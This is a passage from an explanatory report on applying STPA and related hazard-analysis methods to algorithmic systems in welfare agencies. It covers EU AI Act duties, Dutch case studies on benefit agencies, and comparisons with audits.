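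The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider can accept a hazard because it seldom leads to harm. STPA keeps such a hazard on the list of hazards to be addressed. This difference matters for a municipality that considers its errors too marginal to count.

They also differ in how much of the system they cover. Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's *Article 9* text, the provider has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. The table applies this rule to some of the hazards and causes from the earlier cases.

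| Hazard or cause | Who could remove it | Closest legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| The training labels come from selective investigations | Provider | AI Act, Article 9 and the data quality rules in Article 10 |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | Provider or agency | AI Act, Article 9 |
| Overseers see only a score | Provider and agency | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
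| Payment stops before the recipient can reply | Agency | National administrative law |
| Another office supplies an outdated record | The other office | GDPR duty of accuracy |
| Debt collectors mistake a suspicion for proof | The offices that share the record | GDPR duties of accuracy and fairness |
| A €100 shortfall leads to a €9,000 debt | Legislator and courts | Principle of proportionality |

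Which hazards a provider can control depends on what it supplies. A company that delivers only a risk score cannot stop an agency from suspending payments on the same day. If it also supplies the file-handling software, it could build in a month's delay or block a suspension while documents are waiting to be scanned. Article 9 requires providers to consider the context in which deployers will presumably use the system, so such measures arguably belong to the design. The provider still has no influence over the office that sends the wage records.

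Article 27 requires a public agency to assess its own use of a high-risk system before that use begins. The agency must describe the process in which it will use the system, the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. It must also set out how people will oversee the system and what will happen if a harm occurs, including how people can complain, according to the European Commission's *Article 27* page. It then reports the results to the supervisory authority.

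This assessment partly overlaps with STPA. The harms resemble STPA's losses, and a good description of the process would include much of the control structure. But the agency does not have to work out how each harm could come about or state how often the system is wrong. It may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases, and since the Digital Omnibus it may copy relevant parts from its data protection assessment. The preamble suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 does not require it, so a municipality could complete the assessment without talking to any recipients.

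### A law about products or about organisations

The AI Act already requires much more than explanations. It treats violations of fundamental rights, like injuries, as risks in themselves. Besides the duties in the table, providers must monitor their systems after release, and deployers must tell providers about risks that emerge in use. In the Avola scenario where nobody pooled the complaints, the deployer's duty to report risks might have alerted the supplier to a faulty rule, if the engine counted as AI.

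The Act arguably still treats risk as a property of a product. The better evidence for this is Article 9, which applies to every high-risk system. It gives the main analysis to the provider and limits it to what the provider can change. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the EU's legislators also describe the Act's requirements as addressing risks "inherent to AI systems", such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. This is weak evidence about welfare systems, because the legislators were explaining how the Act fits together with product safety law.

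The criticism is right about Article 9 but less so about Articles 26 and 27, which concern how an organisation uses the system. The greater difficulty is that each organisation assesses only its own part. In the childcare benefits scandal, the benefits office could have described its procedures accurately without discovering how debt collectors in another organisation read its files. Parliament would have had no duty under the Act to assess the law that turned small errors into large debts.

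## What happens when agencies and supervisors try hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is meant to cover the whole system, not just one organisation's part. There is little evidence on how it works in government. The main studies are interviews, guidelines and analyses by academics, and Roel Dobbe co-wrote most of them. None reports that an agency changed a system because of a hazard analysis, but they do show how officials think about safety and at which step the analyses tend to stop.

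### What officials consider risky

Delfos and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch professionals at ten public organisations. Half worked for organisations that used machine learning and half for bodies that supervised its use. The researchers asked what the risks were and how organisations could reduce them, and sorted the answers into five groups, but they did not carry out a hazard analysis.

| Group of risk factors | Example from the interviews |
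|---|---|
| Organisational complexity | People who share a responsibility each assume that "it will probably be all right" |
| Underdeveloped safety culture | Staff complete checklists and stop thinking about safety |
| Lack of knowledge | Temporary consultants take what they know with them when they leave |
| Poor data and algorithms | An organisation used a model although its measured accuracy was very low |
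| System complexity | One algorithm's wrong output becomes another algorithm's input |

One data scientist described a mistake that had caused a fierce political reaction and, four years later, still made it difficult to develop algorithms openly. They thought that organisations that tried hard to be transparent suffered most for it. This is a practical obstacle to hazard analysis, because an agency that does the work well ends up with a written list of ways it could harm people, and journalists can ask for that list.

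Delfos and colleagues then compared the answers with Leveson's work and found four omissions. The officials named no explicit safety constraints, like the rule that a passenger train may not move while a door is open. They treated biased data as a problem to fix in the model rather than in the practices that produced the data. They wanted clear responsibilities but did not describe a control structure that would establish them. They also did not mention that systems drift towards higher risk over time.

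The researchers had asked about "risks" in everyday language, so it is unsurprising that nobody answered in safety engineering terms. Some officials described drift without using the word. One imagined a colleague thinking, "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" Another expected that an organisation whose model seemed to work would be tempted to replace skilled staff with cheaper people who only checked the model's output. The absence of constraints from the officials' answers is more significant, because the researchers had also asked how to reduce the risks, and a constraint would have been an obvious answer.

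### An analysis from inside the supervisor

The Dutch Data Protection Authority coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands. While a research intern at the authority, Segeren applied STPA to two benefit agencies for a master's thesis, *Governing Algorithmic Systems in the Social Domain* (2024). The agencies were UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, and SVB, which pays state pensions and child benefit. A shorter version by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, followed in 2025. It does not represent the authority's views.

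The researchers first made an actor analysis, a study of which organisations are involved, what they want and what power they have. They used it to choose six losses:

1. A citizen wrongly receives benefits, deliberately or by accident.
2. A citizen does not use benefits to which they are entitled.
3. An agency sets a benefit incorrectly.
4. A citizen faces unjust or disproportionate investigations or measures.
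5. A citizen does not receive help efficiently.
6. A citizen cannot exercise their rights.

Three hazards can lead to these losses, and the researchers worked out one loss scenario for each.

| Hazard | Losses | Main causes in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms use flawed logic | 3, 4, 5 | Developers know too little about citizens' lives, and agencies monitor only a few performance figures |
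| Algorithms use flawed information | 1, 3, 4 | Agencies exchange data automatically but define and update them differently |
| Citizens misunderstand the role of algorithms | 1, 2, 6 | The rules are complex, agencies explain too little, and supervisors lack powers and knowledge |

The second scenario depends on SUWInet, a network through which UWV, SVB, municipalities and other organisations automatically exchange data on citizens. In an invented example, a man loses his job on 31 December and applies for social assistance in January. His employer pays his last wages of €1,800 on 5 January. One agency records wages under the month they were earned, and another under the month they were paid. If the municipality misreads the date, the man appears either to have earned nothing since November or to have had a job in January. Both records are correct, and a caseworker who could read every rule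 in the municipality's software would still see only an amount and a month, not whether the wages were earned or paid in that month.

A change in one organisation's data can automatically alter decisions elsewhere. Segeren and colleagues suggest that the organisations agree on common definitions, discuss the data they exchange, and map which systems depend on which. They also point out that politicians have pushed for these connections between databases, so the agencies are not free to undo them.

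Segeren mapped the control structure of each of the two agencies, then drew a third map of the institutions around them, including parliament, the ministries, the ombudsman and the press. Enbergs had left the legislature outside the boundary of his analysis of the tax authority's fraud database. On Segeren's third map, a law can be an unsafe control action, for example when parliament adds a rule that makes an already complicated benefit harder to understand.

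The agency maps also show a useful safeguard at UWV. About 70% of the cases its investigators receive come from a risk model, the rest are selected at random, and investigators cannot tell which are which. This eases Rotterdam's dilemma over whether to tell investigators that a model had flagged somebody. If UWV recorded the results of the two groups separately, it would also learn how often randomly selected people had broken a rule.

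However, the evidence behind the maps is thin. Segeren relied mainly on public algorithm registers, official documents and eight interviews. Only one interviewee worked at UWV, and that person spoke only about risk models. Nobody at SVB was available. Some of the connections to SUWInet shown on the agency maps are assumptions. The supervisor could not demand the missing information because its new coordinating department had no formal powers at the time.

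### Why there are no safety constraints

In the first step of STPA, analysts turn each hazard into a constraint, but the 2025 paper omits this. Segeren and colleagues explain that they wanted to understand losses and hazards, and that constraints were hard to write because of the type of system and the breadth of the analysis. They also note that what counts as safe in social welfare is a political question.

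The actor analysis describes the disagreement as "double binds", in which an agency must meet two conflicting demands. It has to use algorithms to work efficiently while protecting citizens from them. It also has to consider individual circumstances but standardise its work, help citizens but pursue fraud, and find solutions that fit each person while treating everybody equally. The priority given to each demand changes with politics. Dutch politicians emphasised efficiency and fighting fraud in the early 2010s, then care after the childcare benefits scandal. More recently, staff shortages and interest in AI have renewed the emphasis on efficiency.

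STPA cannot settle such disputes, as a hypothetical example shows. An agency can investigate 200 people and find 20 who were overpaid, or investigate 1,000 and find 40. The larger programme finds 20 more cases but subjects 780 more people to a needless investigation. The list of losses includes both undetected overpayments and needless investigations, but the method does not determine how many needless investigations are justified to find one overpayment.

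The breadth of the analysis was probably the greater obstacle. Turning the first hazard into a constraint gives "algorithms must not use flawed logic", which is uncontroversial but impossible to check. The constraints that the thesis took from European and Dutch policy documents have the same weakness. They require agencies to prevent discrimination, maintain data quality and be transparent, and Segeren acknowledges that people can interpret these terms in many ways.

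A narrower hazard leads to a more useful constraint. For the man who lost his job, the constraint might be that no municipality may refuse assistance because of another organisation's wage record until someone has checked which period the wages cover. People who disagree about how strictly to pursue fraud could still accept this. HMRC adopted a similar constraint in 2026, when it began giving families a month to reply before suspending their child benefit, although it did so after a public failure rather than by using STPA. Delfos and colleagues likewise expect the approach to be most powerful for individual systems.

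### PHASE, a version of STPA for machine learning

Machine learning developers often find STPA's terminology hard to follow. Rismani and colleagues therefore wrote a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They based it on the sepsis model and the image generators mentioned earlier, and on a system that adjusts insulin doses.

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but changes each to a different degree. Analysts consider social harms, such as loss of privacy, alongside injuries and poor performance when choosing losses. They draw the system boundary around a process, such as collecting data or using the output, because developers control their data and design but not exactly what a model learns. A component can change roles in the control structure, as a sepsis alert does if the hospital starts requiring doctors to follow it.

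The third step, on unsafe control actions, needed the least change. Rismani and colleagues found that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social context than on technical timing. For the fourth step, they added loss scenarios in which a system changes faster than its safeguards, for instance because developers retrain it or people use it for more purposes. They consider such scenarios unique to AI, but the unnoticed extension of HMRC's search of travel records, which was plain data matching, fits the same description.

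The researchers tried PHASE with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presented it at workshops, then revised it in response to comments. These trials could show whether people understood the guideline, but they did not establish whether PHASE uncovers hazards that other methods miss, or whether two teams would reach similar results. An earlier comparison on image generators found STPA more structured than FMEA and better at identifying hazards that come from how a company organises its work. The researchers did both analyses themselves, so the result may partly reflect their experience with each method.

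PHASE also states that developing safety requirements is beyond its scope, though it explains what they are for. Analysts are supposed to write these requirements after the loss scenarios, such as a ban on a certain input or a duty for two teams to consult each other. An official who followed the guideline to the end would have a good list of what could go wrong, but would still have to decide what to change.

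### Arbitrary decisions as a hazard

Legal principles could provide some of the missing constraints. Nouws and Dobbe (2024), in *The Rule of Law for Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration*, start from the idea that the rule of law exists to limit the arbitrary use of power. Drawing on legal scholars, they distinguish four forms of arbitrary conduct:

- Officials decide according to their own will, without a rational basis.
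- Citizens cannot take part in a decision or contest it.
- The people affected cannot predict or understand what the government does.
- A decision is unfair in the particular case.

Software can contribute to arbitrary conduct. An official might cite a risk score only when it agrees with a conclusion they have already reached, and a developer might simplify a vague law in a way that no legislator approved. Nouws and Dobbe therefore treat opportunities for arbitrary conduct as one kind of hazard, which analysts can trace through the control structure like any other.

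They argue that courts tend to miss such hazards because judges correct one decision at a time. Suppose an agency investigates the 1,000 people with the highest scores. A woman in 1,001st place will be investigated if somebody above her moves to another city, although nothing about her has changed. A judge who reads her file will see her score and her circumstances, but the reason for her selection is in other people's files. DUO's students had a similar problem when they contested decisions one by one.

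This approach has a political advantage, since hardly anybody defends arbitrary government. Supporters and opponents of strict fraud control could both accept the constraint that "an agency must not stop a payment without giving a reason that the recipient can contest." The fourth form is more difficult, because people who disagree about whether to make exceptions for individuals will also disagree about what is unfair in a particular case. Nouws and Dobbe admit that scholars have not defined arbitrary conduct well. They also only propose the approach and do not report testing it in an agency.

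Segeren's thesis raises the common objection that system safety puts safety above every other value, and warns that STPA can give too negative a picture as a result. Nouws and Dobbe reply that analysts can use the method to protect any value they select, including the rule of law. That is a good answer for an agency with one value in mind, but it is less helpful when two values conflict, as in the choice between 200 and 1,000 investigations.

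### Time, skill and the analyst's choices

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that PHASE takes expertise and time. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The sepsis model needed less, because a published study already described it in detail.

Defenders of STPA reply that its benefits can justify the effort. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service, or about five person-months if they worked half-time. According to Google's published account, the defects they found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the company had done the analysis earlier, presumably because it would have corrected the defects. The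 paper adds that analysts can begin with the most serious losses and extend the analysis later.

Five months of work costs little compared with the €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. But Google employs many software engineers and can change its own service, whereas a municipality depends on suppliers and on other agencies' data. Officials told Delfos and colleagues that some public bodies never got beyond a "hobbyist level" in machine learning. A municipality could hire a consultant to do the analysis, but someone would still have to update it whenever the system, the law or the staffing changes.

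The results also depend on who does the analysis. In his thesis, Segeren listed deliberate and accidental misuse of benefits as separate losses, but the later paper combines them into one. The childcare benefits scandal showed how much the distinction matters. An agency that lists the two kinds of misuse separately is more likely to notice that they call for different responses.

The worked example in the PHASE guideline concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. The first loss it lists is damage to the reputation of Northpointe, the company behind the software. The others are losses of justice, of the judge's credibility and of privacy. An extra year in prison caused by a wrong prediction appears only indirectly, under the loss of justice, though a defence lawyer would probably have listed it first.

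Rismani and colleagues reply that writing the losses down first at least lets others see and challenge an omission. They recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds analyze the same system and compare their lists. de Troya and colleagues went further by inviting outsiders to correct the map of the benefits rule engine. These measures help, but they add to the cost, and people can challenge a list only if the agency lets them see it.

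Hindsight may have made hazards easier to find in the studies of Rotterdam's model and the tax authority's fraud database, but not in Segeren's, which examined systems that the agencies were still using or developing. SVB was preparing a model to detect possible misuse of state pensions, and planned to train it on cases in which staff had found misuse. Before the model was in use, Segeren warned that this could create a runaway feedback loop. SVB also intended to add random cases, which should weaken the loop. It could test the warning by comparing results for the random cases with results for those that the model selected.

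### Hazard analysis compared with audits

Agencies already commission audits and impact assessments, so they need to know what STPA would add. None of these studies compared the findings of STPA with those of an audit or impact assessment of the same system. Rismani and colleagues offer only a thought experiment, in which auditors test the sepsis model and find it accurate and fair, but overlook the doctor who misunderstands its alarm.

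*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on the history of industrial disasters to argue, as Leveson does, that a component's good scores, for instance for accuracy or fairness, cannot establish that the system is safe. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks cases.) The paper also calls audits and documentation that focus on the model "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because nobody has shown how these lead to safe outcomes. The first argument is persuasive, and the earlier cases support it. But the second also applies to STPA in benefit agencies, where nobody has shown that STPA reduces harm.

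Some audits cover staff and procedures as well as software, as the reports by Rotterdam's Court of Audit and PwC did. The researchers who later applied STPA to the same systems took many of their facts from these reports. An audit can also measure how often something happens, which STPA does not do. A map of DUO's control structure would have shown that staff selected students by hand, but not how unequal the selection was.

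An agency with an existing system and little money would often do better to start by counting the system's outcomes, including the decisions the agency later reverses. STPA has a clearer advantage before launch, when there are no outcomes to count, and for problems that arise between organisations, which an audit of a single agency can easily miss.

No method of finding hazards ensures that an organisation will act on them. Kroll and colleagues also observe that in many of the disasters they discuss, people knew about the danger beforehand, but incentives, culture or finances kept the organisation from acting. They consider the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 a standard example. Officials had also received warnings about Robodebt's averaging and HMRC's travel data.

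Rismani and colleagues argue that a control structure can help even then, because it connects each harm to the people with the power to prevent it. This would make it harder for a manager to claim that a known hazard was somebody else's responsibility, though it would not give that manager a reason to act.
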